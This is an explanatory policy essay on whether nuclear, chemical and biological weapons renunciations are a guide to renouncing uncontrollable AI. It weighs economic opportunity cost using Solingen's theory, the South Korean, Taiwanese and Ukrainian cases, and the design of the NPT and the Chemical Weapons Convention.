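# Economic opportunity cost and the case for renouncing uncontrollable AI

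## What is the economic argument against weapons precedents for AI?

The economic argument holds that weapons precedents are a poor guide to whether the world could renounce dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), because the states that gave up weapons had little to lose economically. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, South Africa dismantled six finished warheads, and nearly every country has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Some people who fear advanced AI cite this record as evidence that the world could also decline to build the most dangerous AI systems. But a government that ends a bomb programme can spend the money on something else, while one that stops the most advanced AI work takes away products that people already use and pay for, along with whatever growth later versions would have brought.

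In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in policy debate. Campaigners for an international ban on advanced AI also draw on weapons precedents. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as some precedent for checking compliance with such a ban.

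A *renunciation* is a decision by a state or company that could build something not to build it, or to dismantle it, so a country that never had the means to make a bomb has not renounced one. The *direct cost* of a programme is the money, labour and materials it consumes. Ending the programme saves these, which is a reason to stop. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. For a renunciation, that means the benefits lost by not building, which are a reason to carry on.

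*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and *superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An *uncontrollable system* is one that its developers could not reliably direct, correct or shut down. This depends on the developers' skill as well as on the system, so better control methods could make an uncontrollable system controllable. A *partial renunciation* gives up only uncontrollable systems, while other AI continues to be developed and used. Most versions of the economic argument are about frontier AI as a whole, or AI in general, rather than uncontrollable systems alone.

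### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past renunciations of weapons had little or no economic opportunity cost.
2. Stopping frontier AI would have a large one.
3. States and firms rarely bear costs of that kind for the sake of safety.
4. So the weapons precedents do not transfer to AI.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that can be tested against what weapons programmes cost, what states received for ending them, and how much of the civilian science they kept. The political scientist Etel Solingen's theory links nuclear restraint to governments that wanted open economies, which would make the bomb the economically expensive option. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also points to a difference in timing: the economic value of nuclear technology was unclear from 1943 to 1951, whereas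 AI is already a major economic technology.

Testing premise 2 requires estimates of growth and revenue, and some way of dividing them between AI that people can control and AI that they cannot. The essay *The history, epistemology, and strategy of technological restraint* lists scientific advances, great wealth, and help against other global catastrophes as benefits the world might forgo. But it attaches those benefits to "safely aligned" systems, meaning roughly ones that act as people intend. Even a generous estimate of the loss may therefore be little help in estimating what an uncontrollable system is worth.

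Premise 3 concerns behaviour, so the useful evidence is the record of profitable technologies that governments have restricted and the conduct of rivals who could gain by breaking a promise of restraint. In a Texas National Security Review study of arms control, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe such restraint as the exception when nations compete to develop and field weapons. If premise 1 is right, lost profits do little to explain why such restraint is rare. Mistrust and the fear of falling behind would be enough to defeat most agreements, and an economic loss would be a further obstacle.

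The economic argument predicts what governments and companies will do. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 column in the Irish Times, rejects the claim that people must embrace whatever technology offers because growth depends on it, and insists that citizens have a right to decide how to manage dangerous technologies. A reader can fully accept the column's position and still expect citizens to choose growth.

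### An accounting rule

The premises fit into one inequality. An actor renounces a technology when

**direct costs saved + risks removed + rewards received > security lost + economic benefit lost.**

Each term is what the actor expects when deciding, which may be wrong. "Rewards received" includes *side payments*, which are money, fuel, trade access or technology that one party gives another in return for restraint. The last term depends on *value capture*, the share of a technology's benefit that goes to whoever decides whether to build it. A company counts its own revenue and mostly ignores what its customers gain beyond the price. A government may count tax receipts, jobs and growth. No cabinet adds up these quantities in a common unit, so the rule can list the reasons for a decision but cannot calculate the outcome.

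Examples of the first four terms are easy to find in nuclear history. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay from September 2026, attributes the Swedish and Swiss decisions to the high price of the programmes, an example of direct cost. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which combined alliance guarantees and market access with a threat to end military support. The guarantees reduced the security lost, and market access was a reward. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons in return for economic and security assistance, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. South Africa's six warheads became less valuable to it because its priorities changed as apartheid ended.

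That list doesn't include lost sales. With the last term close to zero, the other four determine the decision, and they don't always favour restraint. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway, and according to the same essay, the non-proliferation system could do almost nothing to overcome their determination. So a small economic loss makes renunciation easier, but it isn't enough to make it likely.

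Like a weapons programme, frontier AI has an enormous direct cost that stopping would save, but a company spends the money because it expects to earn more back. Suppose, with invented figures on a single scale, that a bomb programme costs 10, earns nothing and provides security worth 15. Its owner should stop if the risks removed and the rewards received for stopping together exceed 5. For an AI programme with the same cost and security value that also earns 40, the threshold is 45. Its owner would have to be paid a great deal to stop, or take the danger very seriously.

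Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. Governments developed nuclear weapons with public money, so a government that gave them up also saved the money. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in autumn 2022, gained 100 million users within months. A government that renounced AI would usually be ordering a private owner to bear the loss, though it would share in that loss through lower tax revenue and slower growth.

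A partial renunciation might be different, because opportunity cost compares a choice with the best alternative. If developers can still build and sell controllable AI, the economic benefit lost is only what an uncontrollable system would have added to that, which could be large, small or negative.

### Two full statements of the argument

The most systematic version of this argument is in Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025). He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest case on every one. His entries follow, slightly condensed.

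| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Military only, limited | Military, high | Military and economic, extreme |
| Dual use | Partly separable | Separable (enrichment levels) | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Reputational cost of building | High (taboo) | High (stigma) | Low (prestige) |
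| Entry barriers | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time scale | Decades of warning | Decades of warning | Years of warning |
| Economic-military convergence | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

The economic argument rests on four of the rows. On strategic value, Dasdan holds that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, so armies lost little by giving them up. Nuclear weapons are valuable for deterrence, but he considers the economic incentive to develop them weak. AI offers armies intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and it offers companies automation and market advantage. These military and commercial incentives reinforce each other.

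The second row is about *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military applications, or both beneficial and dangerous ones. Arms control depends on *separability*, which is how far people can tell a forbidden use or version from the permitted ones and stop it without stopping them. Power reactors typically run on low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors have something to measure. Klyman and Piliero emphasise this contrast between nuclear technology and AI. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep civilian programmes away from bomb-making, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Dasdan argues that civilian and military AI are identical technologies in different settings, and concludes that "stopping military AI requires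 stopping economic AI".

A state gives up less by renouncing a weapon when it has substitutes. An army without nerve gas still has artillery, and conventional weapons can do most of what a banned weapon would have done. Dasdan finds no such fallback for AI, in war or in business, and lists this among the factors that raise opportunity cost. Convergence, the last row of his table, means that an advance in civilian AI also adds to military power. Commercial competition would keep the work going even if rival armies agreed to hold back, and defence ministries would continue it if companies agreed to slow down.

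These entries are Dasdan's own judgements. He gives reasons and citations for them, but no scoring procedure that another researcher could repeat. His table and text are also inconsistent in one place. The table gives nuclear weapons a high reputational cost, while the text describes a mixture of stigma and prestige. He calls his separate index of how hard various problems are to coordinate on heuristic, and its scale "somewhat arbitrary". The table's eight rows are also not independent. Strategic value and convergence both record that AI is useful to armies and businesses, and AI is useful to both largely because of inseparability, which has its own row.

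A more serious difficulty is that Dasdan's comparison counts the benefits of AI in general, such as automation and better logistics, even though he limits his analysis of AI to systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. He assumes that such systems endanger everyone if developers build them without adequate safety measures. In his second row, he says that nobody can separate military from civilian AI, but he does not address there whether anybody can separate controllable from uncontrollable AI, which is the question that a partial renunciation raises.

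Dasdan also maintains that his conclusion would hold even if AI's economic gains proved modest, because no firm can forgo even a small efficiency that its competitors adopt. This reasoning and the game-theoretic theorem at the centre of his paper make his case depend less on the size of the benefit and more on the presence of rivals. Evidence that economists had overestimated AI's contribution to growth would therefore weaken premise 2 but leave most of his case intact.

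The other full statement of the argument is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary from June 2025. In it, Lauren Kahn of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations first argue that AI has more general uses than nuclear technology. The most important geopolitical application of splitting the atom is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses across the whole economy, most of them probably commercial, and Kahn and Horowitz deny that it is a weapon at all. They fear that a policy modelled on weapons control would neglect AI's potential to bring prosperity.

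Their second point is that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a group of states could withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large quantities of them to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Their third point, which bears more closely on opportunity cost, is that the value of AI rises with performance, as it does for engines or aircraft. The strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all-or-nothing, because even one crude bomb transforms a state's position. If that is right, there is no obvious level of AI performance at which a developer could stop without giving up further benefits.

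Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence might bring an all-or-nothing advantage, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their case is therefore stronger against limits on ordinary AI than against a limit on superintelligence alone. They mainly argue against a different proposal, an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. They would prefer standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

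### A strong and a weak reading

The conclusion that the precedents "do not transfer" can mean that weapons renunciations are worthless as evidence about AI, or, more weakly, that they are evidence but anyone who reasons from them will overestimate the chance that states and companies will hold back. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, mentions experts close to the stronger view, who regard nuclear analogies as an irrelevant distraction.

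The strong reading is hard to defend. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and found that many of the lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A proposal to freeze AI development while one country leads could fail for the same reason, regardless of AI's economic value. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear history as the longest record of hostile superpowers working out how to verify each other's promises, and grants that no analogy fully captures AI. Lessons about verification don't depend on the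 bomb having been unprofitable. The premises don't support the strong reading either, since the word in premise 3 is "rarely", not "never". Even Dasdan, who is as pessimistic as anyone here, calls coordination structurally difficult rather than impossible, and says that a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months among major developers would refute him.

None of this affects the weak reading. Negotiators can learn from a weapons precedent how to count warheads without learning whether a government will forgo a major source of growth. If the economic benefit lost was near zero in every weapons case, those cases don't show how decision-makers behave when it is large. That alone would leave the chances of renouncing uncontrollable AI unknown. Concluding that they are low also requires premise 3, which needs evidence from technologies other than weapons that were both dangerous and profitable.

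## Did giving up nuclear weapons cost states money?

A nuclear warhead earns no revenue, so premise 1 is right about the bomb on the narrowest reading. The history of abandoned programmes supports the stronger claim that in several countries building the bomb threatened growth, and giving it up protected foreign loans, export markets and the electricity supply. But other governments deliberately created part of that threat in the 1970s, and some people made their living from the programmes.

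### Solingen's theory

The best-known economic account of nuclear restraint is Etel Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994). Countries such as South Korea and Taiwan faced much the same threats for thirty years, yet their nuclear policies changed during that time. The threats can't explain those changes, so Solingen looks at who was in power and what kept them there.

She sorts governments by the coalitions that support them. A liberalising coalition draws on exporters, large banks, skilled workers and firms that can survive without state protection. It relies on foreign markets, loans, investment and technology. An inward-looking coalition draws on firms that compete with imports, state enterprises and their employees, and politicians who hand out jobs in those enterprises. Nationalist or militant religious movements often join it. These are ideal types, and most real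 governments mix the two.

From the 1970s, a country that kept its nuclear intentions ambiguous, for example by refusing full inspections, lost some of its access to foreign markets, capital and technology. This gave businesses that would otherwise have ignored nuclear policy a reason to care about it. Solingen gives the example of groups that want to import advanced computers. They have no stake in whether their government renounces nuclear weapons until its refusal puts those imports at risk.

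At home, a nuclear programme expands the state, adds to inflation and supports the bureaucracies and protected industries that obstruct reform. A liberalising government already wants to reduce all of these, so giving up its nuclear ambitions helps it against domestic opponents as well as with foreign lenders. An inward-looking government has less trade to lose by pursuing a nuclear programme, which gives it state contracts to award, a loyal constituency and a symbol of national independence.

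Solingen therefore rejects the idea that liberalising governments simply sold the bomb for money, arguing that their coalitions "perceive little inherent benefit in a policy of nuclear ambiguity". This affects the opportunity cost, because a government that valued the bomb but gave it up for a loan must have thought the bomb was worth no more than the loan. If the government had little use for the bomb, the loan was almost all gain.

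The 1994 article compares South Asia, the Korean peninsula, the Middle East, and Argentina and Brazil. Solingen found that no state that had considered nuclear weapons in the previous three decades, excluding the five original nuclear powers, had endorsed a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition. She calls the relationship probabilistic and cites China as a country that trades widely but resists other international rules.

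Solingen's 2007 book *Nuclear Logics* applied her theory to nine cases in East Asia and the Middle East. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book, she explains that leaders who seek power through growth and foreign trade have incentives to avoid several costs of acquiring nuclear weapons, including opportunity costs. In her theory, the opportunity cost of building the bomb is the trade and investment that a country would lose by having it, whereas the economic argument about AI concerns the opportunity cost of not building it.

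Solingen limits her claim to second-tier states, meaning countries that considered nuclear weapons after the first five had them and the world economy had become highly integrated. She accepts that military competition almost by itself explains why the original five built theirs. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both among those five, so her theory doesn't cover them.

### What the programmes cost

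Some programmes were expensive enough to crowd out other public spending. Solingen cites an estimate from Mitchell Reiss's book *Without the Bomb* that a nuclear weapons programme would have required three-quarters of the entire outlay of India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. This figure is a forecast, and it depends on the number of weapons and the delivery systems assumed. The high expected cost did not stop India from exploding a nuclear device in 1974.

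In Argentina and Brazil, governments did cut nuclear spending as part of wider economic reform. Argentina's programme began under President Juan Perón in the early 1950s as a symbol of self-reliance. After a coup in 1955, the armed services divided the state's industrial assets among themselves, and the navy sheltered the nuclear programme for more than 35 years. Economics minister José Martínez de Hoz challenged its cost after 1976, but he lost his post and the navy kept the programme. President Carlos Menem brought the programme under control only in the early 1990s. His director of planning wanted to privatise nuclear activities, and advisers from large Argentine companies helped the government neutralise the sensitive facilities.

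Brazil followed a similar course. Parts of its military ran a "parallel programme" with weapons applications through the 1980s. During that decade, the country suspended payments on its foreign debt. President Fernando Collor, who took office promising to open the economy, closed what observers presumed were nuclear test sites. Brazil and Argentina jointly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990 and approved mutual inspections in December 1991.

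Solingen writes that the multibillion-dollar nuclear investments both countries made in the 1970s were among the main cuts as the state shrank. She gives no breakdown, and the investments were in nuclear technology generally, so they don't show the cost of a bomb, which neither country had built. The direction of the economic effect is still clear, because reformers saw the programmes as a drain on public money and stopped paying for them.

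Sweden's costs are even harder to separate, because its civil and military nuclear work were intertwined. Its early reactor designs used natural uranium and heavy water. They suited a country with its own uranium deposits and could also produce plutonium for weapons, so money spent on them served both purposes. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, it renounced nuclear weapons but continued with nuclear power, as Article IV of the treaty allowed.

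Cost is one explanation for the Swedish decision. *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, a comparative study of states that gave up nuclear weapons or stopped short of building them, puts more weight on politics. Anti-nuclear campaigners in Sweden mobilised on a large scale and isolated the bomb's strongest supporters, even though the neighbouring Soviet Union was expanding its nuclear arsenal. The two explanations are compatible, because a high price would have made the campaigners' case easier to argue.

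### South Korea and the reactor loan

South Korea has the best-documented finances, because declassified American records give the sums involved. President Park Chung-hee's government became interested in nuclear weapons around 1970, when the United States announced that it would withdraw a combat division and cut its forces there from 61,000 troops to 40,000. Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018), a study of American alliances, cites an intelligence estimate that physicists began work on a weapon design in late 1972. In a July 1974 telegram, published in the National Security Archive's document collection *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017), the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted the ability to produce nuclear weapons eventually.

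Park's government also planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or bombs. South Korea could therefore claim an economic reason for the purchase. But in a paper that the National Security Archive has published, American officials judged that South Korea would not need reprocessing for the foreseeable future, and that if it ever did, regional plants or foreign suppliers could do the work more safely and cheaply.

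The same officials considered power reactors far more important to the South Korean economy. Seoul wanted to buy a second American reactor, Kori-2, and had asked for a $132 million loan from the US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, plus $117 million in credits and guarantees.

Those sums add up to $249 million, and the United States used them as leverage. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, officials proposed to warn Seoul that the $249 million credit request would be withdrawn from Congress if South Korea went ahead with the French plant. The State Department cautioned in a cable, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that Congress might well reject the loan unless South Korea dropped its reprocessing plans. According to another cable in the National Security Archive collection, two legislators had agreed to postpone hearings on the loan, and a decision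 was pending on the export licence for the first American fuel for Kori-1, the country's first power reactor. The bank exists to help American companies sell abroad, so Washington was also putting an American sale at risk.

South Korea had a lot to lose economically. Its dependence on imported energy had grown from less than 10% to more than 50% by the early 1970s, according to Lanoszka, and the United States accounted for most of its debt and trade. Its economy was growing by an average of over 10% a year, and Solingen argues that Park's government feared political turmoil if growth stopped. Lanoszka thinks the threat to the nuclear power industry probably mattered more than the threat of general sanctions.

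South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and France later agreed to withdraw its help with reprocessing. The Nautilus Institute's *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8* (2012) contains an Export-Import Bank document from September 1979 about financing two more reactors. South Korea had given up a reprocessing plant of doubtful commercial value and could still seek American finance for reactors it badly needed.

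### Taiwan's resistance

Taiwan also depended on trade. Solingen argues in her reply to reviewers that nuclear weapons would have endangered its foreign investment, its preferential access to export markets, and the large currency reserves that helped it overcome diplomatic isolation. Under American pressure, the cabinet publicly denied that it intended to develop nuclear weapons or acquire reprocessing technology. Taipei Times (2007), drawing on declassified documents, adds that by April 1977 Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a "hot laboratory", a facility for handling highly radioactive material.

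An earlier scholar had asked why Taiwan yielded so readily to American demands. Solingen answers that its leaders' whole strategy for staying in power depended on economic growth. Records released since then suggest that Taiwan was less compliant than the question implies. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes American confrontations with Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and officials in Washington who could not tell whether Taiwan had really given up trying to build a bomb.

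In the late 1980s Taiwan again moved to build a secret plutonium separation facility. American intervention ended this work and led to the closure of a research reactor in 1988, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. South Korea also experimented with plutonium separation and uranium enrichment in the 1980s, in breach of its safeguards commitments, Lanoszka reports.

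This fits poorly with the claim that such governments saw little benefit in nuclear ambiguity, because they kept returning to it at some risk to the trade they depended on. A better description is that they saw a security benefit in a nuclear option but, under pressure, repeatedly decided that it was worth less than what they stood to lose. They were closer to selling a valued option than Solingen allows, although they valued it for military reasons.

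### Ukraine, South Africa and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited warheads, missile factories and many nuclear scientists, but not a full complex for producing and maintaining warheads. Under a 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States, it sent the warheads to Russia and received fuel for its nuclear power stations, along with American aid. Ukraine could not use the warheads in its reactors, but Russian plants could dilute their highly enriched uranium into fuel, so the uranium was worth more to Ukraine's economy once it gave the warheads up. Ukrainian officials also wanted acceptance abroad. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* quotes one who described renunciation as "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations".

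South Africa's foreign ministry also expected national pride to rise if the country disarmed, joined the NPT and became a respected member of the international community. This reward is difficult to put a price on. Foreign governments had imposed sanctions on South Africa mainly because of apartheid, and political reform did more to end them than dismantling six warheads that the government had never publicly acknowledged.

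The same problem arises with Libya, which agreed in December 2003 to end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004, which allowed American oil companies to return. Many of those sanctions were a response to Libyan support for terrorism, so the United States was rewarding other policy changes as well as disarmament. As an oil exporter under sanctions, Libya still had an obvious financial reason to make the deal, and it lost no income by ending its nuclear programme.

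### Jobs, contracts and budgets

Within a country, one group's cost is often another group's income, which the accounts so far have left out by treating each country as a single decision-maker with one budget. Making and maintaining nuclear weapons creates jobs, valuable contracts and secure budgets for companies, government agencies and research institutes. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* treats the people who depend on these benefits, and public belief that the weapons are essential, as the two main sources of resistance to disarmament. In South Africa, the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state arms company and parts of the military and intelligence services privately fought the decision to disarm.

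Most of this income is a transfer from taxpayers, and if the government ends the programme, it can use the same money to employ other people. The country loses little beyond the cost of moving people and equipment to other work, but an engineer may lose a career. Whether such losses affect the outcome depends on who makes the decision. Argentina's navy had good reason to count its nuclear budget as a benefit, and it was strong enough to protect the programme through several changes of government.

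Employees and contractors failed to prevent renunciation in the cases above, but most of them were defending programmes that were small, young or secret. Sweden, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil stopped before they had a weapon, and Ukraine held its inherited arsenal for only a few years. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* defines a "hard case" as a state that dismantles a complete arsenal despite powerful vested interests and a public culture that favours keeping it, and finds no nuclear example that fully qualifies. There is therefore little evidence of how well a long-established weapons industry could block renunciation.

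### Sanctions as a policy choice

Other governments chose to impose the loss of trade and credit that Solingen describes, mostly after India's nuclear test in 1974. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off American aid to countries that traded in sensitive nuclear technology without full international safeguards. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. In the same decade, countries that exported nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set common guidelines for sensitive sales.

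The timing helps to separate two economic reasons for restraint. Sweden signed the NPT before any of these measures existed, so they can't explain its decision, although the cost of its weapons programme might. South Korea and Taiwan decided while the new restrictions were taking shape, and the possible loss of reactors, fuel and credit gave them another reason to stop.

The penalties didn't always work. Pakistan lost American aid under the Pressler amendment, which tied the aid to its nuclear conduct, and in 1992 Japan delayed a $400 million loan over the same concern. In July 1991 Pakistan had expressed interest in signing the NPT, without waiting for India, if the United States restored its aid. It never signed, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

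Rewards could also fail. North Korea ratified the NPT in 1985, after a feeble attempt at economic reform. In Solingen's account, the United States, South Korea and Japan then failed to deliver the better economic ties they had promised, and the reformers lost ground to hardliners in the military and the nuclear establishment. In March 1993 the government announced that it intended to leave the treaty.

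Governments can also withdraw a penalty when they have other priorities. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade, although India had tested weapons ten years earlier and had never joined the NPT. A country that expects a similar exemption has less reason to fear penalties for building nuclear weapons.

Without sanctions and side payments, governments would have weaker economic reasons to give up a nuclear programme, but the bomb still would not be profitable. A government that gave it up would still save the direct cost, and reformers would still want to shrink a costly state industry. Advanced AI differs because any penalty would first have to outweigh the profits, and governments would have to agree to impose it while competing with one another.

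### Security explanations

Many scholars put security first, and South Korea is a good example for their case. Lanoszka asks why Park started a weapons programme at all if his hold on power depended on the exports it put at risk. Lanoszka argues that Park feared abandonment by the United States and was willing to compromise his economic strategy when the alliance looked unreliable. President Gerald Ford's administration seems to have understood this. It threatened the reactor loan, but it also promised to keep American troops in place and offered advanced military equipment. When President Jimmy Carter later planned to withdraw all ground forces, South Korean interest in a nuclear option revived.

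Solingen replies that leaders choose alliances partly because they want to concentrate on growth, and that superpower protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear restraint. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa moved toward restraint without a superpower guarantee, while North Korea and Pakistan kept pursuing nuclear weapons despite superpower commitments. Her theory's predictions have a mixed record. In 1994 she noted that India's nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party was hostile to foreign investment and called for deploying nuclear weapons, and a government led by that party carried out the 1998 tests. She expected the Israeli Labor Party's return to power in 1992 to make Israel more willing to join a regional nuclear agreement, but Israel remains outside the NPT.

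Ford's administration changed the security and economic terms together, so we can't tell from the South Korean case which was decisive. Premise 1 doesn't depend on which side is right, because both agree that the bomb's attraction was military or political. Neither suggests that Park, or anyone else, wanted it to make money.

### Was the bomb a pure cost?

"Pure cost" is a roughly accurate description for a country's economy, but not for some of the people in it. Under the accounting rule, the economic benefit lost was close to zero in each of these cases. The closest thing to an exception is technology such as reprocessing and enrichment, which can supply power stations as well as weapons. South Korea gave up a potentially useful capability when it cancelled the French plant, although American officials, who were not neutral, thought it would be cheaper to buy the service elsewhere.

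Other economic considerations often favoured renunciation. Argentina and Brazil saved public money, Ukraine received fuel and aid, Libya regained access to trade, and South Korea protected its reactor programme. Some of these benefits were deliberate rewards, and the size of some is uncertain, but none of these governments had to give up a profitable industry to renounce nuclear weapons.

Premise 1 therefore holds for nuclear weapons, in a stronger form than its supporters usually give it. Some of these states stopped their weapons programmes partly because they wanted economic growth, so they are poor evidence that a government would give up growth for safety. The desire for growth helped end the South Korean programme, but it would give a government that expects its growth to come from advanced AI a reason to keep building.

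## How did weapons treaties keep the civilian uses of the same science?

The main weapons treaties are partial renunciations. Governments that joined them gave up nuclear explosives, poison gas or germ weapons, but the treaties let them keep their nuclear power stations, chemical plants and vaccine laboratories. These renunciations cost little economically, partly because negotiators designed them that way. A low opportunity cost can therefore come from how a rule is written as well as from the technology, a point often missing from the economic argument.

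### Nuclear energy

The NPT defines its ban by the type of device. Article II, as given in the *Text of the Treaty* from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The ban applies whatever the device is for, so a government can't avoid it by saying a bomb is meant for digging canals.

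The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits nearly every use of nuclear science short of an explosive device. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information. Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency on the uranium and plutonium in their civilian programmes. Much as in an audit, inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements and look for missing material. The same article requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

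The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully separate civilian from military use. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that a state can claim the article's benefits only while it honours its promise not to build weapons. But the treaty doesn't prohibit enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so a member can legally master the hardest steps in making a weapon and then withdraw on three months' notice under Article X. Inspectors also can't count material they don't know about. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared nuclear material.

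### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines weapons by purpose because the same chemical can have civilian and military uses. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that some solvents in ballpoint-pen ink can also serve as ingredients for mustard gas. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and holds types and quantities that fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. A laboratory may make a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, but a tonne would be more than that purpose requires.

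Inspectors can't measure intent, so the convention also sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, sets out the criteria in its *Annex on Chemicals*. Broadly, the less commercial use a chemical has, the tighter the controls. The table adds the American figures that Senator Joe Biden gave in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of a hearing on ratification.

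| Group | Commercial use | Main threshold for reporting | Expected number in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Little or none | None given | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: other direct ingredients | Limited | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients | Wide | 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other "discrete organic chemicals" | Wide | 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

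Most companies in the last row only had to file a short form. Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics producers were exempt. The schedules guide inspectors but don't define chemical weapons, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal as a weapon even if no schedule lists it. The treaty therefore already banned the Novichok agents, which the Soviet Union developed, as weapons before members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

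Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to develop, produce, transfer and use chemicals, and prohibits them from maintaining trade restrictions that are incompatible with the convention, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI* page. OPCW's *Promoting chemistry for peace* describes combining a ban with open trade as a "very delicate balancing-act". The convention still limits how much of a Schedule 1 chemical even a legitimate laboratory can make. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review* reports that the US government certifies to Congress each year whether those limits are significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms.

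### Why American chemical companies supported a ban

The Chemical Manufacturers Association campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention when the Senate debated ratification in April 1997. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his members did not make chemical weapons but did make products for medicine, crop protection and fire prevention that others could turn into weapons. He said this gave them a responsibility to prevent misuse. He also argued that the convention would hold foreign competitors to rules that American firms already followed.

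The companies had helped to write the treaty. They worked with successive administrations for about 20 years, shaping the inspection procedures and testing them at real plants. Their main concern was protecting trade secrets. They obtained the right to negotiate a "facility agreement" that sets out what inspectors may see at a particular site during routine inspections.

They also had a commercial reason to want ratification. Members of the convention had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-member countries after April 28, 2000 (Federal Register, 1999). If the Senate had rejected the treaty, that ban would have applied to trade with American companies. The association originally estimated that this put $600 million a year in export sales at risk. The White House repeated the figure in a fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (Federation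 of American Scientists).

At the hearing, Webber corrected the original estimate, saying the association's best estimate was now $500 million to $600 million in combined imports and exports. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, said that a month earlier the association had lowered its upper limit for lost sales to $227 million. He added that exports of a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of that figure and went largely to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber had no numbers for amiton with him. The industry exported over $60 billion of chemicals a year, so even the original estimate came to about 1% of its exports.

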